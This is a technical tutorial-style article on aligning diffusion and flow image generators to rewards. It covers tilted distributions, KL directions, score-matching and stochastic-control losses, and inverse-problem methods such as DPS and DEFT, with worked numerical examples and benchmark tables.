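# Aligning generative models to a reward with and without real training data

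## What reward alignment is and where data enters

Reward alignment adapts a pretrained generative model so that its samples score higher on a chosen measure, the reward, while staying close to what the model already produces. Most of the work concerns image generators. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion is pretrained to imitate a large collection of captioned pictures, and that objective contains no term for a well-formed hand or a correctly spelled shop sign. Reward alignment adds such a term, either in a later training stage or by changing the sampling procedure. The same mathematics applies to recovering a sharp image from a blurred or incomplete measurement.

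Some alignment methods need samples from outside the model, such as real photographs, pairs of images that people have ranked, or images matched with their measurements. Others use only the reward and the model's own outputs. Researchers often call these methods data-free, although building the model, and usually the reward, already required a lot of data.

### How diffusion and flow models generate

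A generator is a model that turns random noise into an image or other sample. Diffusion models do this by learning to undo noise. Training takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the noise level t rises, aₜ falls from about 1 to about 0, so xₜ changes from mostly image to mostly noise. The training program drew the noise ε itself, so it can train a network to predict ε from xₜ and t by minimizing the squared error. This error is the diffusion loss, which *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes as the widely used simplified objective.

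If a pixel has value 0.8, the noise draw is −0.4 and aₜ = 0.5, the noisy pixel is about 0.28. Solving the equation for x₀ gives 0.8 if the network outputs −0.4, and 0.7 if it outputs −0.3, so a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. At high noise levels, though, many clean images fit the same xₜ, and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average, which is blurry. A sampler therefore starts from pure noise, removes a little of it, runs the network on the result, and repeats until it has a clean image.

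The same network also estimates the score, which is the gradient of a distribution's log-density and points in the direction in which samples become more probable fastest. Chen explains that the score at noise level t is approximately the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − aₜ). This view of the network matters more for alignment because adding a term to the score changes where the sampler ends up, which is one way to get a reward into a diffusion model.

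Flow models learn a velocity. Training draws a noise sample z and a data sample y, joins them by the straight line (1 − t)z + ty, and fits a network that predicts y − z from a point on the line and the time t. Many such lines can pass through one point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Generation follows that velocity from noise to image in small time steps. The score describes how the density changes locally and the velocity describes how samples move, as *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) puts it, and a fixed formula relates the two. (That paper, like many others, runs time the other way, with data at 0 and noise at 1.)

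Each step requires at least one run of a large network. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for generators, reports dozens to hundreds of steps per image. A method that learns from the model's own outputs must run all of these steps for every new sample. One-step generators map noise to an image in a single run. They include the older generative adversarial networks and newer designs such as MeanFlow, which learns an average velocity over an interval of time. Sampling from them takes little compute, but they have no chain of intermediate noisy images. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing alignment methods need such a chain.

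### Rewards and inverse problems

A reward is a function that takes a sample, usually together with its prompt, and returns a number. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists prompt alignment, aesthetics, human preference and physical consistency as examples of what rewards encode. Some rewards are rule-based, such as a program that reads the lettering in a generated picture and compares it with the words in the prompt. Others are neural networks fitted to human judgements.

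Most visual rewards approximate a true preference that nobody can evaluate directly, and they are accurate only near real images, according to *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Such a reward is called a proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality people care about falls.

An inverse problem starts from a measurement y of an unknown signal x. The standard form, which *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) uses, is

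y = A(x) + n

where A is the measuring process and n is noise. A might blur the image, or average each block of sixteen pixels into one. Many sharp images produce nearly the same y, so the full answer is a distribution over images, the posterior. It weights each candidate by how plausible it was beforehand and by how well it explains the measurement. That second factor can serve as a reward: r(x) = log p(y | x), the log-likelihood. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² it equals −‖y − A(x)‖² / (2σ²), up to a constant. Anyone who knows A and the noise level can write this reward down without collecting a single training example. No such formula stands behind a preference model.

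### The tilted distribution

The usual target of alignment is the tilted distribution. Start from a reference distribution p, for instance the one the base model samples from (the base model is the pretrained generator before alignment), and reweight it:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x) / τ) / Z

Here τ is the temperature, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A low temperature magnifies differences in reward, so it strengthens alignment. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, multiplies the reward by an inverse temperature, while Lee and colleagues call the multiplier itself a temperature, so in their notation a high temperature means stronger alignment.

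Suppose a base model can produce only three images, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At temperature 1, alignment multiplies the probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives the third row of the table.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
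| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, temperature 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Tilted, temperature 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 |

At temperature 1, the model has a mild preference for C, but the three images are closer to equally likely than they were in the base model. Halving the temperature to 0.5 makes the model produce C almost every time. Variety therefore rises before it falls as the temperature drops.

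*Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Denker, Padhy and colleagues, 2025) obtains three familiar tasks from this formula by changing r. The formula describes preference tuning when r is a reward model learned from human feedback, and sampling from a class c when r is a classifier's log-probability that x belongs to c. When r is the log-likelihood of a measurement, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the tilted distribution is the posterior of the inverse problem. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (2026) also treats Bayesian inverse problems and reward-guided generation as examples of one set-up.

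The three-image table applies to all of them. If the rewards 0, 1 and 3 are log-likelihoods, the observed measurement is about 20 times as probable when the true image is C as when it is A. The temperature-1 row is then the correct posterior, with the probability of C rising from 5% to 42%. The temperature-0.5 row would be wrong because it counts the same measurement twice. The temperature must be 1 in an inverse problem and in sampling from a class. In preference tuning, the temperature τ is a free choice that sets how far to trust the reward.

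Text-to-image models already do something close to tilting whenever they generate an image. Classifier-free guidance computes the score with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Lu shows that guidance at strength 1 gives the correct conditional score if both learned scores are exact, but at other strengths it does not give the score of the corresponding tilt on clean images. Strengthening guidance has a similar effect to lowering the temperature, but the target distribution is different.

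The tilted distribution is also the solution of an optimisation problem. It is the distribution q that maximises

average reward under q − τ · KL(q ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q moves away from p. Lu proves the claim by writing out the definition, which gives KL(q ‖ p*) = KL(q ‖ p) − (average reward)/τ + log Z. The left side reaches its minimum of zero only at q = p*, and log Z does not depend on q, so the maximum lies at p*. In the example at temperature 1, the unchanged base model scores 0.40. Producing only image C scores roughly zero, since its reward of 3 is offset by a penalty of about 3.00. The tilted distribution scores 0.87, the highest of any mixture.

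The target distribution is much easier to write down than to sample from. The obvious method is to draw many images from the base model, weight each by exp(r/τ) and resample. Of 1,000 draws in the example, about 50 would be image C, and at temperature 0.5 those 50 would carry 89% of the weight. With real images and a demanding reward, a handful of samples can carry nearly all the weight. A diffusion model can instead be steered during sampling, because the score of the tilted distribution at noise level t equals the base score plus the gradient of log hₜ(x). Here hₜ(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over all the clean images that the noisy image x might turn into. This method is the h-transform, and computing the added gradient exactly requires averaging over those unknown clean images. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions of complexity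 theory, no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution in the worst case, even approximately. Practical methods approximate the added gradient, and they can use outside data to do so.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between the model being trained, q, and the reference, p, depends on their order. The reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over samples from the model being trained, while the forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over samples from the reference or from data.

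The model that has collapsed onto image C has a reverse KL from the base model of about 3.0, which is large but finite. Its forward KL is infinite because the base model produces A and B and the trained model never does. Suppose another model reproduces the base model half the time and otherwise produces a fourth image, D, that the base model cannot make. Its forward KL is only 0.69, because samples from the base model never include D, but its reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL therefore penalizes a model for dropping images the base model produces, while the reverse KL penalizes it for adding images the base model cannot make.

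The same asymmetry appears when a model is too limited to match the whole tilted distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the reverse KL as often mode-seeking, meaning that the model concentrates on a few high-probability regions of the target, which avoids bad outputs but may drop some good ones. Minimizing the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on selected samples.

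The direction of the KL divergence also determines what kind of reference can be used. A forward KL needs only samples from the reference, so a folder of photographs is enough. Ye and colleagues use the fact that, for a diffusion model, minimising the forward KL is the same as minimising the diffusion loss on that folder. A reverse KL needs the reference's density or score at the points the trained model visits, which a pretrained model can supply. A folder of photographs ordinarily doesn't provide either, but Lee and colleagues estimate the score from reference samples with a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram.

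### Where data can enter

Data can enter at four points, and an alignment method controls only the last two.

| Point of entry | Typical data | Present in data-free alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Captioned images | Yes |
| Training the reward | Ranked image pairs, labelled images | Yes, unless the reward is a rule or a known likelihood |
| Alignment loss | Real images, preference pairs, image–measurement pairs | No |
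| Regulariser (the term that limits drift) | Real images | No |

In the strict sense, data-free alignment uses no real samples in the alignment stage, though it still uses prompts, the base model and a previously trained reward. Data-dependent alignment uses real or externally supplied samples in the loss or the regulariser. A data-free method can still depend heavily on human labelling. *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) presents an "image data-free" method for one-step generators and describes a three-stage pipeline: pretraining, reward modelling on human preference data, and alignment. Only the alignment stage needs no image data. Its reward is an off-the-shelf preference model, so human comparisons of images still shape the outcome indirectly.

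Other papers use "data-free" in different senses. *Self-NPO* (2025), which has also appeared with the subtitle *Data-Free Diffusion Model Enhancement*, uses neither preference pairs nor a reward model. It trains a deliberately weakened copy of the generator on the generator's own samples, then uses guidance to steer away from what the copy would produce. However, one variant of the training procedure saves time by starting from real images with noise added, so that variant would not be data-free under the strict definition. Denker and colleagues describe their approach as operating "without additional data", by which they mean that the training dataset is synthetic. The model generates samples, an acceptance rule filters them, and the model is then trained on the accepted samples with the diffusion loss.

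Labelling a whole method data-dependent or data-free can mislead, because the same algorithm can be either. Ye and colleagues, for example, regularise with a diffusion loss on a dataset that may be "real or synthetic". Their method is data-dependent when the dataset contains real videos, but it was data-free in their text-to-image experiment, where they used images generated by the base model. It is therefore more useful to ask which samples went into the alignment stage of each experiment and where they came from.

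### Tilting the base model or tilting the data

The reference p in the formula for the tilted distribution can be either the base model's distribution or the distribution of real data. Ye and colleagues write the goal of alignment as a tilt of the data distribution. They observe that ordinary reinforcement learning only approximates this goal because its reference is a frozen copy of the base model, so how close it gets depends on how well the base model matches the data. The method of Lee and colleagues accepts either reference.

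The gap between the two matters because tilting preserves the ratio of probabilities that the reference gives to any two images with equal rewards. Tilting can therefore correct only the faults that the reward measures, and everything else comes from the reference. Suppose one in five of the base model's pictures of people has a malformed hand, and the reward does not depend on hands. After tilting the base model, the fraction is still one in five at every temperature. If the reference is instead a set of real photographs in which one in a thousand has such a hand, the fraction stays at one in a thousand.

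*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used reward models for aesthetics, preference and image–text agreement and found that they all fail to penalise structural artifacts. Their training data may be part of the reason. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, note that the usual preference datasets compare one generated image with another, so even the preferred image may have visible flaws, and a reward model trained on such pairs takes on their biases. To remedy this, they use professional photographs as the preferred examples.

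Real data help only if they are of good quality and suit the purpose. Those photographs came from photography platforms and passed through an aesthetic filter, then a second filter that kept images of above-average colourfulness. A model anchored to them should move towards realism, but presumably also towards the style favoured by the human and automated selection, which doesn't help a user who wants a pencil sketch. A small dataset may also contain few images that score well on the reward, in which case tilting it runs into the same shortage of useful samples as before. If the "data" are really samples from the base model, the target is again the tilted base model, which keeps the base model's faults.

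### Reward gained, cost, and what is lost

Comparisons between these methods depend on three quantities. The first is the reward gained over the base model, ideally at a stated amount of training, since most methods can increase the gain by training longer. In the three-image example, the gain is 1.15 at temperature 1 and 2.34 at temperature 0.5.

The resources a method needs include the number of images it must generate and score, computing time, memory and, for data-dependent methods, the cost of collecting the data. A method can need a lot of one and little of another. Scoring can take a large share of the computing. Ye and colleagues trained a video model with 2 billion parameters on 256 GPUs and one with 14 billion on 1,024, and used another 512 GPUs to run the reward models. Their experiments took about a million GPU hours in all. Chen and colleagues built their preference set from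 just 512 pairs. GPU hours and preference pairs measure different things, and neither figure is much help in estimating what the other group's method would need on the same model.

Loss of quality or diversity is the hardest thing to measure because it cannot be seen in the training reward. Researchers measure it with reward models not used in training, measures of variety, or human votes. Ye and colleagues collected about 9,600 blind side-by-side comparisons of videos. In one test, after 256 rounds of training, two standard reinforcement-learning methods had raised the reward well above the base model's, but voters still preferred the base model's videos. The voters were fifteen researchers, a narrow panel for judging general taste, though a broader one is hardly needed to spot blur and jitter.

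## Two training losses for the same target

The h-transform's added gradient, ∇ log hₜ, can rarely be computed exactly, so many alignment methods train a network to approximate it. This gradient minimises two quite different losses. The score-matching loss is a plain regression at one noise level, but it requires samples from the tilted distribution. The stochastic-control loss needs only the reward, but every update involves simulating the model.

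### Deriving the h-transform

Take a clean image x₀ from the base distribution p and add noise up to level t. Let q(x | x₀) be the density of arriving at the noisy image x, and let pₜ(x) be its average over all clean images, which is the density of the base model's noisy images. If the clean images come from the tilted distribution instead, the noisy images have density

p*ₜ(x) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/τ) · q(x | x₀) dx₀

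By Bayes' rule, p(x₀) · q(x | x₀) equals pₜ(x) · p(x₀ | x), where p(x₀ | x) is the distribution of clean images that could lie behind x. The factor pₜ(x) comes out of the integral, and what remains is the average of exp(r/τ) over those clean images, which is hₜ(x):

p*ₜ(x) = pₜ(x) · hₜ(x) / Z

Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant Z:

∇ log p*ₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log hₜ(x)

The last term is the h-transform's correction. *DEFT* (Denker, Didi and colleagues, 2024) proved this decomposition for inverse problems, and Denker and colleagues' importance fine-tuning paper extended the proof to any reward. Flow models have an equivalent rule. With data at time 0 and noise at time 1, *DOHF* (2026) gets the aligned velocity by subtracting t/(1 − t) times the same gradient from the old velocity.

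In the three-image example at temperature 1, a noisy picture that will become A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1 has h ≈ 2.9. If a small change to its pixels raises the probability of C to 0.2, h increases to about 4.8. The correction pushes the sampler towards that change while the picture is still mostly noise.

A case with a single number in place of an image can be solved completely. The unknown x has prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A measurement with noise variance 1 reads 2. The prior and the measurement are equally precise, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 0 and 2, and the posterior is N(1, 1/2). The base score is −x at every noise level, and the correction is

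∇ log hₜ(x) = √aₜ · (2 − √aₜ · x) / (2 − aₜ)

At pure noise (aₜ = 0) the correct push is zero, because x carries no information about the clean value. At aₜ = 1 it is 2 − x, the gradient of the log-likelihood. A common shortcut for steering without training evaluates the likelihood only at the average clean value, which amounts to setting the denominator to 1. At aₜ = 1/2 and x = 0, the shortcut gives a push of 1.41 instead of the correct 0.94.

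### The score-matching loss

Let sₜ be the frozen base score and uₜ the correction to learn. Draw x₀ from the tilted distribution, pick a noise level t, add noise ε to obtain xₜ, and minimise the average of

‖ sₜ(xₜ) + uₜ(xₜ) + ε/√(1 − aₜ) ‖²

A least-squares fit converges to the average of its target given the input. Here the target for sₜ + uₜ is −ε/√(1 − aₜ). Its average given xₜ is the tilted score, so the best uₜ is ∇ log hₜ. Apart from the weight on each noise level, this is the ordinary diffusion loss.

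Each update uses one noise level per sample and does not require running the sampler or differentiating through the base model. The reward does not appear in the formula. It affects training only through the choice of samples, which are usually unavailable. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "dataless regime", where the base model and the reward define the target but no samples from it are available. A collection of well-liked photographs is not a substitute, because a model trained on it would learn the distribution of those photographs, which depends on who took and collected them, rather than the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/τ).

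Inverse problems are the main exception. With real images and a known measuring process, we can simulate a measurement y of each image x₀, and x₀ is then an exact draw from the posterior given y. Each y has only one such draw, but a network that takes y as input can learn from all the pairs together, as *DEFT* does. Labelled images serve the same purpose for sampling from a class. Preference models have no comparable data because no process turns an image into a measurement.

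Reweighted samples from the base model can replace the missing ones only in small problems. In the one-number example, 1,000 weighted draws from the prior are about as informative as 445 draws from the posterior, by the usual formula for effective sample size. With ten independent numbers, each measured in the same way, 1,000 such draws are less informative than one draw from the posterior. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with dimension, and even a small image has thousands of dimensions.

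### The stochastic-control loss

The other loss comes from stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a noisy system at the lowest cost. A stochastic sampler moves the noisy image along a drift that depends on the score, then adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σₜ²Δ, where Δ is the length of the step. Adding uₜ to the score shifts the mean of the step by σₜ²uₜΔ. Two Gaussians with the same variance v and means a distance d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2v), which here is ½σₜ²‖uₜ‖²Δ. The sum over all steps is the control energy. It equals the KL divergence between the trajectories of the steered and unsteered samplers when both start from the same noise. The loss is this energy minus the reward:

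average of [ ½ ∫ σₜ² ‖uₜ(xₜ)‖² dt − r(x₀)/τ ]

The average is over on-policy samples, which are trajectories drawn from the steered model as it is at that point in training.

The minimiser is again ∇ log hₜ. To see this, write P, P* and Pᵘ for the trajectory distributions of the base, tilted and steered models. Base trajectories read backwards are clean images from p with noise added step by step, and tilted trajectories are images from p* with noise added in exactly the same way. The ratio P*/P for a trajectory therefore depends only on its clean image, and equals exp(r(x₀)/τ)/Z. Substituting this ratio into the definition of the KL divergence gives

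KL(Pᵘ ‖ P) − (average reward)/τ = KL(Pᵘ ‖ P*) − log Z

Lu proves the same identity for single samples rather than whole trajectories. The left side, the free energy, equals the control loss up to a constant. The right side is smallest when Pᵘ = P*, so minimising the control loss produces the tilted distribution without using any samples from it.

*A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) shows that, with the right weight on each noise level, the score-matching loss also equals a KL divergence between trajectories, the forward KL(P* ‖ Pᵘ), plus a term that adds only noise to the gradient. For three standard noise schedules, that extra term is infinite because ε/√(1 − aₜ) grows without limit as the noise level approaches zero. Practical training uses a gentler weighting, so the exact KL interpretation no longer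 holds.

The direction also affects how hard the optimisation is. *A Taxonomy of Loss Functions for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Domingo-Enrich, 2024) describes the forward divergence as strongly convex in the correction u. The control loss is not convex, but its gradient is zero only at the correct u. These guarantees apply when u can be any function and do not carry over to the weights of a neural network.

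### The price of simulation, and ways to lower it

The control loss is an average over samples that depend on u, so its gradient has to account for how the samples change with u. The direct way is to differentiate through the whole sampler, which requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory, or keeping some and recomputing the rest.

REINFORCE, a classical reinforcement-learning estimator, avoids this by multiplying each trajectory's total cost by the gradient of its log-probability. It needs no derivative of the sampler or the reward, so it also works with a rule-based reward such as a text-rendering check. However, its gradient estimates have high variance. Suppose training in the one-number example starts with the model equal to the prior. The derivative of the expected misfit, ½(2 − x)², with respect to the model's mean is −2. Differentiating through the sample estimates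 this derivative with variance 1, while REINFORCE estimates it with variance 21.75. REINFORCE therefore needs about 22 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting the average misfit, 2.5, from each cost lowers the variance to 10.5 without changing the expected gradient.

VarGrad takes the subtraction further. At the optimum, the quantity

log(Pᵘ/P) − r(x₀)/τ

equals −log Z for every trajectory, so its variance across a batch is zero. VarGrad uses that variance as the loss. The trajectories can come from any sampler, so the program can treat them as fixed and need not differentiate through the steps that produced them. *VarGrad* (2020) identifies the estimator as REINFORCE with a baseline computed from the other samples in the batch, and proves that it has lower variance than plain REINFORCE under certain conditions.

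Trajectory balance replaces the batch average with a number k learned along with the network. The loss is the squared difference between the quantity above and k, and k converges to −log Z. When the samples are on-policy, the gradient of this loss is on average proportional to that of the KL divergence, according to *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) finds that in this case the two methods differ only in how they update the baseline.

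With both techniques, memory use still grows linearly with the length of the trajectory because the log-ratio contains a network output from every step, as Denker and colleagues point out in the importance fine-tuning paper. In a small test for *DEFT*, they fitted 26 trajectories of up to 140 steps onto one graphics card with these losses, compared with 16 trajectories of up to 80 steps with direct differentiation. They also found that computing gradients for a random 20% of the steps worked about as well, although it introduces a small bias and more variance.

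Adjoint methods suit differentiable rewards. After simulating a trajectory, the program solves a second equation backwards in time to find how sensitive the final cost is to the noisy image at each step. Memory use can stay constant, but the backward pass adds computing time. Adjoint matching turns these sensitivities into regression targets for u and drops terms that average to zero at the optimum. The backward pass can still be slow on a large model. *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) restricts it to the last few steps, which cut the time per update on FLUX.2-Klein, a flow model with 4 billion parameters, from 345 seconds to 32.

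Variance alone can decide whether a method is usable. Domingo-Enrich compared the losses on small synthetic problems with known solutions. The continuous adjoint method and REINFORCE have the same average gradient, but the adjoint method performed well throughout, while REINFORCE was the worst of the losses that converged. VarGrad's log-variance loss and the trajectory-balance type of loss also did noticeably worse than the adjoint methods, but they work when the reward has no gradient or when there isn't enough memory to differentiate through the sampler.

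Adjoint matching shows that regression can work without samples from the target distribution if the regression target is correct. Putting the model's own samples into a score-matching loss is riskier. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe in their 2026 comparison that no theory guarantees convergence to the tilted distribution, even for versions that include the reward's gradient. Li and colleagues have since designed regression updates for on-policy samples that lower the reverse KL at every stage and converge under mild conditions. Their proofs assume that each regression is solved exactly.

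### The Gaussian example by both routes

Suppose the model can produce any normal distribution N(m, v) and the only information is the prior, the measurement and its noise level. The free energy, leaving out a constant, is the KL divergence from the prior plus the expected misfit:

½(m² + v − 1 − log v) + ½((2 − m)² + v)

Its derivative with respect to m is m − (2 − m), which is zero at m = 1. Its derivative with respect to v is 1 − 1/(2v), which is zero at v = 1/2. These values give the exact posterior, and the calculation uses no data.

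| Model | KL from prior | Expected misfit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, N(0, 1) | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Posterior, N(1, 1/2) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Nearly a point, N(2, 0.01) | 3.81 | 0.005 | 3.81 |

Without the KL term, only the misfit column counts. The best model is then a single point at 2, which fits the measurement perfectly but treats the measurement noise as signal. It retains no uncertainty about x and nothing from the prior. Training a text-to-image model on reward alone likewise pushes it to produce whichever image scores highest.

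The data route starts from samples of the posterior. With 20 samples, the fitted mean has a standard error of √(0.5/20) ≈ 0.16, so it typically lands between 0.84 and 1.16. The fitted variance has a similar standard error, about a third of its true value. Halving these errors takes four times as many samples. Simulation also has sampling error, but the program can reduce it by drawing more trajectories, whereas the dataset is fixed. A flexible network would do worse than this two-parameter fit because it could memorise the 20 values.

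### When the two losses give different answers

The equivalence assumes that the base model's score is exact. Suppose the true prior is N(0, 1) but the base model has learned N(0.5, 1). The control loss then leads to a mean of 1.25, and more simulation does not reduce the error. The score-matching loss with true posterior samples still leads to the correct mean of 1, because the learned correction compensates for the base model's error. With eight samples, the standard error of the fitted mean is 0.25, as large as the error from the wrong prior. With more than eight, the score-matching loss is more accurate on average. Real base models have errors of unknown size, so it is hard to predict how many samples the score-matching loss needs to become the more accurate choice.

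The control loss also assumes that the starting noise has no influence on the final image. Its energy term penalises changes to the steps but leaves the distribution of starting points unchanged. If the starting noise accounts for half of the output's variance in the one-number example, minimising the control loss gives a mean of 0.67 instead of 1. If it determines the output completely, as in the usual noise-free sampler of a flow model, the model in theory stays at the prior. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias with a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much noise early in the trajectory that the final image no longer depends on the starting point. The schedule is needed only during training, and the finished model can use a noise-free sampler. The problem is minor for standard diffusion models, because the bias shrinks exponentially with the length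 of the noising process, as *DEFT* shows. Guo and colleagues keep the noise-free sampler during training because it converges faster, and accept that the result is not exactly the tilted distribution.

Optimisation can also stop short of the minimum, particularly when the target has several separate peaks. A model trained only on on-policy samples learns nothing about a peak it never samples. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues tested this in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024), using a base model that samples from 25 Gaussian clusters and a reward that rules out all but nine. Reinforcement learning without a KL term collapsed onto some of the nine, and versions with a tuned KL term still sampled the clusters in inaccurate proportions. Relative trajectory balance, their version of the trajectory-balance loss for a pretrained base model,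 came close to the target distribution.

That loss works with trajectories from any source, so it can also help when the model misses peaks. If samples with high probability under the target distribution are available, the program can add noise to them step by step and train on the resulting trajectories. If those samples are real images, the training then depends on real data.

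## Inverse problems: paired examples or the measurement alone

In an inverse problem, the h-transform's correction is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ), the log-probability of the measurement y given the noisy image xₜ. A sampler can approximate this gradient at every step without training. A small network can also learn it, either from clean images paired with their measurements or from the likelihood of one measurement.

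| | Guidance during sampling | Fine-tuning on pairs | Fine-tuning on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images needed for alignment | None | Ten to a few thousand in published tests | None |
| Formula for the measuring process A | Required | Optional if real pairs exist | Required |
| Training | None | Once per type of measurement | Usually once per measurement |
| Main source of error | Approximate correction | Too few or unsuitable images | Incomplete optimisation |

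All three take their prior from the base model.

### Guidance without training

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) is the best-known method of this kind. At each step, it runs the base model on xₜ to get x̂₀, the average of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. It then applies A to x̂₀ and backpropagates the squared error between the result and y through A and the base model. The sampler takes its usual denoising step plus a correction that reduces this error.

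Using the average image in place of the whole range of possible clean images is the shortcut that gave a push of 1.41 instead of 0.94 in the one-number example. DPS works with any differentiable A, and a user can change the blur or the missing region without retraining.

Most implementations also discard the known noise level. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) explains that these implementations replace the factor 1/σ² with a tuned constant ζ divided by the current size of the misfit. This amounts to using a likelihood proportional to exp(−2ζ‖y − A(x)‖) instead of the Gaussian one. The user then has to choose how much weight to give the measurement, which Bayes' rule already determines.

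Later methods replace the single point x̂₀ with a Gaussian centred on it, whose variance adds to the measurement noise. In the one-number example, the clean value has variance 1 − aₜ given xₜ, so the denominator becomes 1 + (1 − aₜ) = 2 − aₜ. The push is then exact, but only because the prior in that example is Gaussian. ΠGDM sets the variance from the noise schedule. Song et al. (2023) reported in *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ΠGDM was competitive with diffusion models trained for specific tasks. TMPD estimates the variance from the base model's derivatives. These Gaussian formulas have a closed form only for linear measurements with Gaussian noise.

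Many large generators work on a compressed version of the image, and the decoder that turns it back into pixels is nonlinear, so even a simple blur becomes a nonlinear problem. Askari, Luo and colleagues (2025) handle this in *Latent Refinement via Flow Matching for Training-free Linear Inverse Problem Solving* by approximating the decoder with a linear function around the current estimate. They also describe DAPS, which instead draws a clean image that takes account of the measurement, then adds noise back to it before continuing. They say DAPS is particularly effective for nonlinear problems but gives weaker guidance for linear ones or when noise is low.

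Linear problems also allow stronger guarantees. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) splits the image into the independent directions in which A acts. In directions where the measurement is precise enough, the sampler uses the measured value with the right amount of noise added. In the other directions, it relies mainly on the base model. The paper proves that this sampler is consistent for the posterior.

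### Learning the correction from pairs

*DEFT* (Doob's h-transform Efficient FineTuning) keeps the base model frozen and trains a second network to supply the correction. Denker and colleagues report that this network is usually 4 to 9% of the base model's size. For ImageNet, the second network had 23 million parameters and the base model had about 550 million.

Training uses the score-matching loss on simulated pairs, with y as an extra input. The frozen model predicts the noise in xₜ, and the small network adds its correction.

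The small network also receives information about the measuring process. Its output has the form

N₁(xₜ, x̂₀, g, t) + N₂(t) · g

where g is the gradient of log p(y | x̂₀) with respect to x̂₀. N₁ is an image network, and N₂ produces one number, the weight on g at noise level t. DPS differentiates the same likelihood with respect to xₜ, so it has to go back through the base model. DEFT stops at x̂₀, which saves time and lets it work with a model that returns predictions but does not allow access to its weights. In the imaging experiments, N₁ started at zero and N₂ at 0.01, so training began close to the unchanged base model.

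Denker and colleagues tested this design on chest CT scans and measured pixel accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means about half the squared error. The full design reached 35.81 dB. A version that received x̂₀ and a rough reconstruction of the measurement, but not g, reached 34.04 dB. Removing x̂₀ as well lowered the result to 26.62 dB, so most of the benefit came from giving the small network the base model's estimate.

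The main tests used 256 × 256 ImageNet images, 1,000 for training and another 1,000 for evaluation. The table gives PSNR followed by the kernel inception distance (KID). KID compares the statistics of reconstructed and real images, and a lower value means a more realistic set. Of the baselines not yet introduced, DDRM is a fast method for linear problems, RED-diff optimises each reconstruction separately, and I²SB is a model trained for the particular task.

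| Method | Inpainting | 4× super-resolution | Nonlinear deblurring | Seconds per image, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 21.27 / 15.28 | 24.83 / 10.01 | 17.57 / 12.89 | 100.6 |
| ΠGDM | 20.30 / 4.50 | 25.25 / 10.9 | – | 10.2 |
| DDRM | 20.72 / 2.50 | 25.32 / 14.0 | – | 1.2 |
| RED-diff | 23.29 / 0.86 | 25.95 / 10.0 | 21.21 / 66.8 | 28.3 |
| DEFT | 22.18 / 0.29 | 24.92 / 1.78 | 25.16 / 0.34 | 4.4 |
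| I²SB | 23.26 / 0.24 | 23.95 / 0.004 | – | – |

On the two linear tasks, inpainting (filling in missing regions) and super-resolution, DEFT produced the most realistic images of the methods that reuse a general model, while RED-diff was more accurate pixel by pixel. A method that samples the posterior should lose some pixel accuracy, because an exact posterior sample has, on average, twice the squared error of the posterior mean, which corresponds to a 3 dB lower PSNR. The posterior mean, however, is blurry and would have a poor KID.

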